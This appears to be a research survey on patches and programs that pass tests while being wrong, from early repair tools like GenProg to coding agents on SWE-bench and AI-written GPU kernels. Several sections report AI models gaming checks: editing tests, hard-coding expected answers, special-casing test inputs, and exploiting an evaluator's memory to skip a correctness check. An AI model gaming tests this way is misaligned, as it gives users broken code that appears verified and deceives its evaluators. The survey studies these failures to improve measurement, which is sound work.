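The most direct way to find unintended solutions is to have experts read the accepted ones. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from eight repair tools. Five developers compared each patch with the original human fix. All five agreed on 118 patches, and a majority agreed on 187. Labels from researchers who had built some of the tools matched the majority 89% of the time. In the remaining cases, the researchers had called ten patches correct that the developers judged incorrect, called two incorrect that the developers judged correct, and left nine undecided. The developers took longer to judge these disputed patches, which suggests that expert reading is least reliable for subtle errors.

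Held-out tests, which the optimizer never sees, take less effort and leave less room for bias, but they detect only the errors they trigger. In the same study, two automatic test generators together exposed 51 of the 152 patches that most developers had judged incorrect.

Different ways of measuring exploitation can give results that differ several-fold. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, rechecked patches from three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When they ran all of the projects' tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They also had a language model write tests to expose differences from the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Different behaviour is not always wrong, though. Of 77 such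 patches they examined by hand, 28.6% were certainly incorrect. They estimate that 11.0% of all accepted patches were wrong.

Researchers using a formal language can compare a result with a stronger reference specification. *CLEVER* (2025) asks a model to write a specification from a prose description and then prove it equivalent to a hidden one. The model's program must also satisfy the hidden specification. An equivalence proof covers every input, which no test suite does, but it only shows that two formal statements agree. The sorting contract that permits the empty list came from *CLEVER*. If a reference has such a flaw, a correct specification will fail and only one that copies the flaw will pass. Failing to find an equivalence proof also doesn't show that two specifications differ, since the proof may just be hard.

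### Coding models on flawed tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided the grading problem by creating tasks with no intended solution. They altered the tests in SWE-bench and in LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, so that the tests contradicted the prose description. They told models to follow the description and counted every pass as cheating. When they changed a single expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. When they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

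More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The instructions often mattered more than the model. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Differences between models may therefore reflect how well they follow instructions as much as how well they find loopholes.

These numbers are weak evidence about formal settings. In the small model's terms, c is zero, so the benchmark measures how often a model reaches an unintended solution when no intended one exists. Many passes also relied on editing the tests or returning an object that counts as equal to everything, which a sound proof checker would not accept. A contract with contradictory requirements has no solutions. The tasks with one altered value are closer to formal settings because they resemble a misstatement,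 and a program with a special case for that input could satisfy a formal version too.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 larger tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and hidden tests combine them. Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, so the gap between the two pass rates measures how much the visible tests missed. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. The gap also includes honest failures to make features work together, which are still unintended solutions but don't show that a model was looking for a loophole.

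*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) had agents work on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. The table compares these three benchmarks' results with those of Stroebl and colleagues.

| Study | What it measures | More capable models | More attempts or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroebl and colleagues | Wrong programs per accepted program | Lower | Higher |
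| Zhong and colleagues | Passes per impossible task | Generally higher, but lower for newer Claude models | Higher (33% to 38% on average) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Smaller | Often larger, especially the worst gaps |
| Gabor and colleagues | Hard-coded answers and edited tests | No clear overall trend; lower for newer Anthropic reasoning models | Not varied |

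More search tended to make outcomes worse in all three studies that varied the amount of search. The effect of capability was mixed and often favourable. Both patterns fit the small model.

### Separating strength from everything else

Trends over time are harder to interpret. Gabor and colleagues note that stronger models solve more problems honestly on a fixed benchmark, so they may now cheat on harder tasks instead. If newer tools are used on harder tasks, the share of unintended solutions may rise even though the tools have improved.

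Specifications change between model generations too. MBPP, another set of Python problems, has three tests per task, while its successor MBPP+ adds about a hundred. An older model tested on MBPP and a newer one tested on MBPP+ could have different unintended shares only because the tests differ.

Researchers also relabel or remove troublesome cases. Long and Rinard dropped 36 of the 105 defects in their original benchmark because the supposed fixes were deliberate changes in functionality. Gabor and colleagues separated out nine ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some valid answers. OpenAI's coding agent Codex hard-coded answers to four of these nine but to only one of the other 145, so its hard-coding rate is 3.2% with the ambiguous problems and 0.7% without them. Both decisions are reasonable, but an earlier study that did not make them would have reported a different rate for the same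 tool.

Detection may also get worse as solutions get subtler. Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors, which caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. If stronger models' unintended solutions are harder to spot, the measured rate of cheating could fall while the true rate stays the same.

To isolate the effect of optimizer strength, researchers could start with a fixed set of specifications with known gaps and a repaired version of each. One model would attempt them all with different budgets, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. Graders who knew neither the budget nor the version of the specification would judge the accepted solutions. Separate results for each specification would show whether any rise in exploitation comes from selection on a score or only from reaching harder tasks. Researchers could then repeat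 the experiment with larger models from the same family.

Researchers can find the gaps beforehand. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) identified 28 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests accept a wrong patch from the model Sonnet 5.5. Across 134 publicly submitted systems, the pass rate on these tasks was 28.6 percentage points higher than on others of the same rated difficulty. Some of the extra passes are probably unintended solutions, though the tasks may also be easier in ways the ratings don't reflect.

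Several recent studies have run parts of such an experiment. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trains models on the same tasks with either MBPP's tests or the larger MBPP+ set, which isolates the effect of the specification. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and finds substantially more exploitation by R1-Zero, whose training relied more heavily on reinforcement learning. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of optimizer strength alone.

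*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) has the cleanest measure of ground truth. It trained the same model for 150 steps against an exact verifier and against several weakened ones, and scored every output with the exact verifier. On new problems, the true score rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 with the exact verifier. With a weakened verifier that rewarded padded answers, the true score fell to 0.667 in one run, and the weakened verifier's score did not show the decline. One of the other weaknesses did no harm, so the outcome depended on the type of weakness as well as the training.

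## Did wrong patches become more common as program repair improved?

For more than ten years, researchers have been checking which of the patches that repair tools return really fix the bug. Few other fields have a record this long, and it covers tools of very different strength. In the earliest studies, nearly all the patches that passed the tests were wrong. Today's coding agents do much better, though how much better depends heavily on how their patches are graded.

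### How a repair tool finds a patch

A test-based repair tool starts with a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. The failing tests expose the bug, and the passing tests check behavior the patch should preserve. The tool first ranks the program's statements by how suspicious they are, usually putting those that run in failing tests but rarely in passing ones at the top. It then tries edits to suspicious statements, running the tests after each edit, and returns the first edit that passes them all.

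*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (Martinez, Durieux and colleagues, 2016) describes a case where each of these steps worked and the result was useless. A function in a Java mathematics library draws random samples and returns them in an array. It crashed when it tried to store a sample whose type did not match the array's, and the library's developers fixed this by making the array more general. Two repair tools instead deleted the line that stores the samples. The function stopped crashing but returned an array with no samples in it. The patch passed because the failing test requested one sample and checked only that the array's length was one.

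### Patches that delete the problem

GenProg, the best known of the early tools, evolves its patches. It starts with a random population, scores each patch by the tests it passes, and recombines and mutates the better ones. It inserts only code copied from the same program, on the theory that the programmer probably got similar logic right elsewhere. RSRepair uses random search instead, and AE tries candidate patches in a fixed order. According to the original papers, GenProg fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs, AE fixed 54 of the same defects, and RSRepair fixed all 24 in its evaluation.

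Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg's patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found that 304 of the 414 gave a wrong output on at least one test input. The scripts that ran the tests had missed this because many of them checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error. For the PHP interpreter, the testing script was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could count as a success. These defects were in the checker rather than the specification.

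Most of the patches that did pass were still wrong, because the specification didn't rule them out. GenProg had plausible patches for 18 defects but correct ones for only 2, and AE had plausible patches for 27 but correct ones for only 3. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting a piece of code or inserting an early exit. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, and removing the feature made the test pass. One patch removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, an image library, and brought back a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code. Another left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

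Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts a return statement, or deletes a statement. On this benchmark, Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, which equalled or beat each of the other tools, even though they used more elaborate searches.

Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After two more tests ruled these out, it found no patches. This is probably because GenProg's search space contained correct patches for only about 3 of the 105 defects. In the small model's terms, c was zero for nearly every task, so lowering u could only leave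 the search with no patches. The evolutionary scoring also helped little, because most defects had a single failing test. The unpatched program already scored almost as well as a complete fix, so there was no gradual improvement for the search to follow.

### Independent tests, and a comparison with students

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues tested GenProg and RSRepair (there called TrpAutoRepair) on much smaller programs, which let them measure correctness without relying on anyone's judgment. They collected 998 buggy versions of six short C programs from students in an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites, so the researchers could give a repair tool one and hold back the other. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment, and an automatic tool generated most of the other from a model solution.

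Given the instructor's tests, each tool found a patch for nearly 60% of the programs. These patches passed every test the tool had seen, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests.

One student's program was supposed to return the median of three numbers, but it failed when the first number was the largest and the third was the median. GenProg patched it using the automatically generated test suite. The patch made the program return the third number in most cases where the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the suite's six tests, (2, 0, 1), had a second number smaller than the first, and its median is the third number, so the patch passed. But given (6, 2, 8), the patched program returns 8 instead of 6. The student's original program had failed one of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched version failed two.

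Smith and colleagues also varied how many of the instructor's tests the tools could use. More tests led to better patches on average, though the effect was statistically clear rather than strong. When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break working behaviour than to repair anything. This result is more worrying because most software people use is already in that condition.

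The students' own fixes often failed held-out tests too, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the tools were good, because the students were also searching against a checker, some of them more or less at random. They could submit as often as they liked, and after each attempt they learned only how many tests had passed. Experienced developers are a harder standard to meet. In the larger C programs that Qi and colleagues studied, the human patches were typically correct and usually changed or added logic where the tools had removed it.

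### Tools that used more than the tests

SPR and Prophet did much better on the same C benchmark. Long and Rinard report that, of the benchmark's 69 real defects, GenProg and RSRepair each correctly patched one, AE and Kali each patched two, SPR patched 11 and Prophet patched 15. The two newer tools could make more useful kinds of edit, so they could produce correct patches, and their rules for what to try first gave them a fair chance of finding those patches among the wrong ones.

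Constraint-based tools work out what value a suspicious expression would need for each test to pass, then use a solver to construct an expression that produces those values. Nopol does this for the conditions in "if" statements. Martinez and colleagues ran Nopol and Java versions of GenProg and Kali on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. They judged 11 of the 84 resulting patches correct and 61 incorrect, and lacked the expertise in the software to judge the other 12. Nopol patched the most bugs, but it produced no more correct patches than the Java version of GenProg.

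In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) compared an early constraint-based tool, SemFix, with its successor, Angelix. They ran both tools on the student programs from Smith's study (IntroClass) and on programs from a programming contest (Codeflaws). The table shows their results beside the earlier ones, counted by bug rather than by patch. The percentages are comparable only between tools on the same benchmark.

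| Benchmark | Tool | Bugs with a plausible patch | Correct | Wrong | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C programs, 105 defects | GenProg | 18 | 2 | 16 | 89% |
| C programs, 24 of the 105 | RSRepair | 10 | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| C programs, 105 defects | AE | 27 | 3 | 24 | 89% |
| C programs, 105 defects | Kali | 27 | 3 | 24 | 89% |
| C programs, 24 defects with a correct patch in reach | SPR | 21 | 11 | 10 | 48% |
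| C programs, 24 defects with a correct patch in reach | Prophet | 22 | 15 | 7 | 32% |
| Defects4J, 224 bugs | GenProg for Java | 27 | 5 | 18 (4 undecided) | 67–81% |
| Defects4J, 224 bugs | Kali for Java | 22 | 1 | 18 (3 undecided) | 82–95% |
| Defects4J, 224 bugs | Nopol | 35 | 5 | 25 (5 undecided) | 71–86% |
| IntroClass, 225 programs | SemFix | 99 | 13 | 86 | 87% |
| IntroClass, 225 programs | Angelix | 81 | 20 | 61 | 75% |
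| Codeflaws, about 650 programs | SemFix | 56 | 18 | 38 | 68% |
| Codeflaws, about 650 programs | Angelix | 81 | 37 | 44 | 54% |

For the C programs and Defects4J, "correct" means that researchers found the patch equivalent to the developers' fix. For IntroClass and Codeflaws, it means that the patch passed a held-out test suite, which is an easier standard. The SPR and Prophet rows include only defects that have a correct patch in the tools' search spaces, which favours the tools. The figure of 61 for Angelix is slightly uncertain because the paper's breakdown by assignment adds up to 63.

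A smaller share of Angelix's patches than SemFix's were wrong on both benchmarks. One difference is that Angelix looks for the expression closest to the programmer's original. To test how much the choice of solver matters, Le and colleagues replaced Angelix's solver with each of two general-purpose synthesizers, which received the same constraints but ignored the original expression. On Codeflaws, Angelix patched 81 programs, and 44 of the patches were wrong. The substitutes patched 91 and 92, but 76 and 80 of those patches were wrong. The tests and constraints were the same, so Angelix's extra correct patches must have come from how it chose among the expressions that fit. A preference for small changes makes sense because most faulty programs are nearly right. Angelix's advantage was much smaller on IntroClass, where 75% of its patches were wrong, against 80% and 81% for the substitutes.

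Unlike Smith and colleagues, Le's group found little sign that more tests made patches better. On IntroClass, 72 of Angelix's 86 patches were wrong (84%) when it used a quarter of the tests, and 52 of 66 were wrong (79%) when it used three quarters. The extra tests mainly made it harder to find any patch. Constraint-based tools may be less sensitive to coverage, as the paper suggests, but the two studies also measured patch quality differently. Le's group counted a patch as wrong if it failed a single held-out test, whereas Smith's group measured the fraction of held-out tests each patch passed.

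Other researchers wrote templates for common kinds of fix, and later trained neural networks to turn faulty code into repaired code. Both methods draw on human patches, much as Prophet does. The accuracy of the early template tools is harder to judge. Qi and colleagues repeatedly asked for the patches made by PAR, a prominent template tool, and never received them.

### Coding agents on SWE-bench

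Language models have since become the dominant approach to program repair, and SWE-bench has become the field's main benchmark. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of September 2025. The best entry resolved 76.8% of the issues.

GenProg could run the full test suite on every candidate patch. An agent on SWE-bench receives the code and a written description of the problem, but not the tests used to evaluate its patch. It can write its own tests, but it can't keep trying patches until the official tests pass. The description also gives it some information about what the developers wanted, which GenProg didn't have.

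Some wrong patches still resemble earlier ones. Wang and colleagues, who estimated that 11% of the accepted patches from three agents were wrong, describe an issue in SymPy, a mathematics library. Creating a point with automatic evaluation turned off caused an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were real numbers. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. An agent called CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, much as Kali might have done, so its patch lets points with imaginary coordinates through.

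*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a higher rate. It used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

Most of the errors were subtler than deleting a feature. In one Django issue, the developers' patch converts a database password to text before passing it to another program. Twenty-five of the agents' patches left out the conversion but still passed the original test, because its only password was already text. Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as errors of logic and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

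Stronger tests can also be too strict. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that those for 53 tasks required incidental details of the developers' own patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%.

Higher-ranked agents did not have a larger share of wrong patches. According to the scores in the paper, the new tests rejected 359 of the 1,931 accepted patches from the top five agents (18.6%) and 20.0% of those from the other 25. The gap is small and the agents all had fairly similar scores, so this is weak evidence about how the share changes between generations.

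Reviews by software maintainers provide some evidence across model generations. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 265 accepted patches from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025. They also reviewed human patches that the projects had merged, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They rejected about a third of the human patches. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have merged only about half of the AI patches.

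Many of the maintainers' objections were to untidy code, which does not make a patch an unintended solution. The kind of objection changed over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. With the next two Claude models, the gains came largely from fewer serious failures and tidier code. Test scores rose about ten percentage points a year faster than the rate at which maintainers would merge the patches. That estimate is shaky, and the difference is no longer statistically significant if one counts only models that were the best available at release.

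### Better tools or different grading?

The share of patches that were wrong fell from 89% for GenProg to somewhere between 10% and 20% for coding agents. These figures come from two benchmarks in two programming languages and use several definitions of "wrong", so changes in measurement could explain part of the fall.

Grading alone can change the measured rate that much. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. Yu and colleagues rejected twenty times as many. If their tests still miss errors, the true rate of wrong patches is higher than 20%.

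The choice of tasks matters too. Martinez and Franch note that entries moved from an older selection of SWE-bench tasks to SWE-bench Verified, which leaves out tasks that reviewers considered too hard or impossible. The median score is 46.6% on Verified and 32% on the older selection. Under the small model, dropping hard tasks should also lower the wrong share. But harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from the more difficult SWE-bench Pro, additional tests lowered agents' scores by 16.5 percentage points on average, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

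Tests can also reject correct patches. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models look for tests that require details the task doesn't mention. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. The top 30 entries on Verified resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. When the researchers relaxed the tests, 61% of the 2,186 failed patches on flagged tasks passed. Some of these may still be wrong, but each correct patch that a test rejects inflates the share of accepted patches that are wrong.

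The evidence for real improvement is strongest where the benchmark stayed fixed. Prophet beat SPR on the same patches and tests, and Angelix beat its two substitutes with identical constraints. In both comparisons, the better tool had information that the tests lacked about how people write patches or what the original programmer had written. GenProg produced no correct patches when it was rerun with better tests but no improvements to the tool, which supports the same explanation.

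Grading also seems unlikely to account for the whole change. The maintainers rejected patches for untidiness as well as for errors, yet they would have merged roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests, whereas only 2 of GenProg's 18 patched defects had a correct patch. None of these studies ran GenProg and a modern agent on the same bugs, so the exact size of the improvement is unknown, but a large part of it is probably real.

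The newer tools improved mostly by better predicting what a correct fix looks like, which raises c in the small model. Enlarging Prophet's search space without improving its predictions had the opposite effect.

### The number of wrong patches

The number of wrong patches did not always fall when the share of patches that were wrong did. On IntroClass, SemFix produced 86 wrong patches and Angelix produced 61. On Codeflaws, the wrong share fell from 68% with SemFix to 54% with Angelix, but the number of wrong patches rose from 38 to 44 because Angelix found patches for many more programs. AE left 24 of the C defects with only wrong patches, compared with 16 for GenProg, and correctly fixed just one more.

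On SWE-bench Verified, the stronger tests rejected an average of 73 patches from each of the 30 agents, or about 15 for every 100 tasks attempted. GenProg wrongly patched 16 of 105 defects, which is also about 15 in 100. The match is a coincidence, since the benchmarks have little in common. Still, the agents produced no fewer wrong patches per task than GenProg, even though a much smaller share of their patches were wrong. Because developers now use coding agents on far more code than GenProg was ever used on, the total number of wrong patches that pass their tests has almost certainly risen.

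## What do synthesis and superoptimization accept when only tests judge?

Unlike a repair tool, a superoptimizer starts with a program that already works and searches for the shortest or fastest program that does the same thing. The original program is a complete specification, since running it gives the right answer for any input. Checking a candidate against it is still hard, because two programs can agree on every input tested and differ on another.

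### Massalin's shortcut

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) described the first such tool. It took a short piece of machine code and generated every sequence of instructions from a chosen list, shortest first, until one matched the original. The first version compared programs exactly, by turning each into a logical formula. It checked about 40 programs per second, fast enough to find replacements of up to three instructions.

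Massalin then ran each candidate on a few inputs and compared its answers with the original's. This raised the rate to 50,000 programs per second, enough to find programs of about a dozen instructions in a few hours. Massalin picked the inputs by hand so that most wrong programs would fail immediately. For the signum function, which returns −1, 0 or 1 depending on a number's sign, the first three inputs were −1000, 0 and 456. These eliminate programs that always give the same answer and programs that return their input. The tool then tried every integer from −1024 to 1024. It found a version with four instructions and no conditional jumps, while an ordinary compiler produced nine instructions.

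Massalin dropped the exact comparison because the exact formulas did not fit in memory for most functions of interest, and because programs very rarely passed the tests and then failed the comparison. Massalin read the surviving programs instead, and none had turned out to be wrong when the paper appeared. Cox's later explanation of the method, *Superoptimizer* (2008), likewise says that sequences that pass are usually right and that a person can check them.

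The signum tests have a gap because all their inputs fit in 16 bits, while the function takes 32-bit numbers. A variant of the four-instruction program that used only the lower 16 bits would pass every test but wrongly classify 40,000 as negative. Massalin's tool was unlikely to return many programs like this because it tried instructions in a fixed order and didn't use the tests to find their gaps. A four-instruction program is also too short to hold a table of 2,049 answers.

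### STOKE tests first and proves afterwards

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, replaced this exhaustive search with a random walk. Their tool, STOKE, repeatedly makes a random edit to a program, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two of them. It gives each candidate R a cost relative to the original program T:

c(R; T) = eq(R; T) + perf(R; T)

The first term is zero only if the two programs are equivalent. The second is lower for code with a shorter estimated running time, which STOKE calculates from the typical delay of each instruction.

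STOKE always accepts an edit that lowers the cost. It accepts an edit that raises the cost with probability

exp(−β × increase in cost)

(One of the paper's equations shows a ratio of costs here, but its definitions imply a difference.) With the paper's β of 0.1, STOKE accepts an edit that adds 10 to the cost 37% of the time and one that adds 50 less than 1% of the time. Accepting some bad edits helps it escape dead ends and lets it pass through incorrect programs on the way to a faster correct one. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives each term a weight, so a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a few wrong bits during the search. But at the end, STOKE returns only programs whose first term is zero.

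An automatic prover can establish that a candidate is equivalent to the original program, but it completed fewer than 100 comparisons per second on the paper's benchmarks. STOKE can run almost 500,000 tests in the same time. By default, it therefore generates 32 test inputs, counts how many bits of the candidate's output differ from the original's, and adds penalties for errors such as invalid memory accesses. It calls the prover only when this total reaches zero. The bit count also lets the search detect partial progress, which a yes-or-no result from the prover would not.

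STOKE used this method to rewrite a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library as 11 instructions. The new code ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of a standard compiler at full optimization, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. The prover verified that the new code was equivalent to the original.

Schkufza and colleagues do not report what fraction of test-passing candidates failed the proof, only that the number of failures needed to produce a reliable set of tests is "quite low". Together with Massalin's experience, this suggests that a few dozen well-chosen tests can be a good filter for short code without loops, but neither paper gives a rate to compare with those from program repair.

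Partial credit also led STOKE towards wrong programs. One benchmark function rounds a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test. STOKE failed to build this function and two others from scratch, and all three had a simple wrong program one bit away. A tool that accepted nearly correct programs might have returned the zero program. STOKE required an exact match, so it improved the original code instead, which worked well in all three cases.

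### Turning wrong candidates into tests

When a proof of equivalence fails, the prover can supply an input on which the two programs differ. STOKE can add this counterexample to its tests, so the same wrong program cannot pass again. Padhi and colleagues studied this loop, which is known as counterexample-guided synthesis.

Suppose a tool has to rediscover the absolute-value function, starting with one test and trying simple programs first. The reference is an existing program that computes the function correctly.

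| Round | Tests | Candidate that passes them | Result of comparison with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 → 5 | Return x | Differs at −3, where the reference returns 3 |
| 2 | 5 → 5, −3 → 3 | Return 3 if x is negative, otherwise x | Differs at −7, where the reference returns 7 |
| 3 | 5 → 5, −3 → 3, −7 → 7 | Return −x if x is negative, otherwise x | Equivalent |

If the tool had checked candidates against only the first test, it would have returned its input unchanged. The second candidate hard-codes an expected answer, as some coding models do. Each of these unintended solutions adds one round to the loop, along with a test that excludes it. Trying simple programs first also helps, because a program that hard-codes answers must grow with every counterexample, while the correct program stays the same length.

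The loop needs a full reference. Without one, the prover could not find the difference at −3, and the tool would have no way to learn that the right answer there is 3. The loop also needs a prover that can handle the programs being compared, and STOKE's could not handle programs that contain loops. The search space must also contain a correct program. When Qi and colleagues added tests that excluded GenProg's wrong patches, GenProg soon had no patches left to return.

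### Generated code without a full reference

Language models usually write code from a prose description, and evaluators check it with a limited set of tests. Early benchmarks of this kind accepted many wrong programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, and a new dataset of contest problems with extra generated tests. The paper puts the rate of false positives (wrong programs that pass the tests) at 30–60% for existing datasets and 4% for the new one. The same reported success on the older datasets would therefore have been much weaker evidence that AlphaCode's programs were correct.

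*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) strengthened HumanEval in a similar way. Its tool, EvalPlus, asks a language model for test inputs and mutates them to produce many more. The new benchmark, HumanEval+, has roughly 764 additional tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). These tests caught a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original ones, which lowered models' scores. A reduced version with one forty-seventh as many tests, or about 16 per problem, was similarly effective, so most of the benefit came from a small number of well-chosen inputs.

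False positives matter more when a model gets many attempts. The usual score for such benchmarks, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k programs passes the tests. Suppose a model never writes a correct program for a problem, but 1% of its wrong programs pass the tests. Its score on that problem rises from 1% at pass@1 to 63% at pass@100.

### The ceiling on resampling

Stroebl and colleagues explain that resampling appeals to developers because a system can seemingly keep trying until it gets a correct answer. The fraction of tasks with at least one correct sample does keep growing as the number of samples increases by several orders of magnitude. But to benefit fully, the system needs a verifier that accepts the correct solution and rejects everything else, and unit tests sometimes accept a wrong program before the system reaches a correct one.

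In the small model, more draws do not change the unintended share, so that share limits the accuracy resampling can reach. The limit is lower for weaker models, since more of their passing programs are wrong. The earlier weak model is right 10% of the time, and 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If all tasks are equally hard, unlimited resampling brings its accuracy to about 88%. A strong model that is right 90% of the time does better with a single attempt and no tests.

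The best number of draws also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the earlier example of 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard tasks, ten draws per task return 625 right answers and 73 wrong ones, while 1,000 draws per task return 915 right and 721 wrong. If one wrong answer cancels the benefit of one right answer, the net benefit falls from 552 to 194. The best number in this example is about 40 draws per task, for a net benefit of about 770. After that, each draw adds more wrong answers than right ones, because most of the unsolved tasks are hard ones where unintended solutions are much more common. Someone who could discard wrong answers without any effort would want to keep drawing.

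### GPU kernels and the reward for speed

Superoptimization has returned on a larger scale in AI-written GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. In a typical benchmark, the AI receives a reference program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and must write a faster version in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The evaluator has a full reference, as Massalin and STOKE did, but normally compares outputs only on test inputs and accepts small numerical differences. Kernels that pass are then judged on speed, so a kernel that skips some of the work has an advantage if it still passes the tests.

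In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, and Lange and co-authors described their archive of results as a "verified" dataset. Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

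*Kevin* (2025) describes a flaw in the checker for KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing problems. The tested kernel could receive the same memory that the reference program had just used for its output. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer would then pass, because the correct values for the rest were already there. Clearing the memory first would fix this for every problem.

The KernelBench problems also had weaknesses. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a new version of Sakana's system on 200 of them and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the problems with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels on the flawed problems had apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times. KernelBench also tested each problem with a single input configuration, so a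 kernel could pass even if it failed on other configurations.

A proof of equivalence would not have fixed all of these problems. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identified three benchmark problems whose reference programs always output zero. One subtracts each group's average from its numbers, then averages the result. A kernel that just returns zeros is mathematically correct and can appear 30 to 200 times as fast, but the benchmark was meant to reward a fast implementation of the calculation. The reference programs did not express that aim, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the three problems.

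They also tested kernels from seven recent models on inputs that were larger, smaller or negative. The most extreme failure involved ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test inputs are all between 0 and 1, so ReLU doesn't change them. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the test's dimensions, and otherwise computed ReLU properly. It passed the standard test with a measured speedup of 374 times. Tests with other dimensions would have missed the shortcut, but negative inputs exposed it.

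On 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one model's kernel passed the standard tests and failed the new ones. Some of these failures were numerical errors rather than exploits. Failures of both kinds were most common on the simplest problems, affecting 26 of the 100 with a single operation but only 2 of the 50 that involved a whole neural network. This goes against the assumption in the small model that unintended solutions are relatively more common on harder tasks. A likely reason is that simple operations such as ReLU have easy shortcuts, while a long chain of calculations offers fewer ways to skip work and still get the right output.

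The new evaluation reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of this drop occurred because Zhang and colleagues also turned on a hardware feature that makes PyTorch faster, which has nothing to do with exploitation. On the problems that combine several operations, this change alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new tests then lowered it only to 0.85.

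After both changes, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two language models reviewed them and agreed that six looked like exploits. A manual check confirmed four, or 0.9% of the kernels. One or both models may have missed others.

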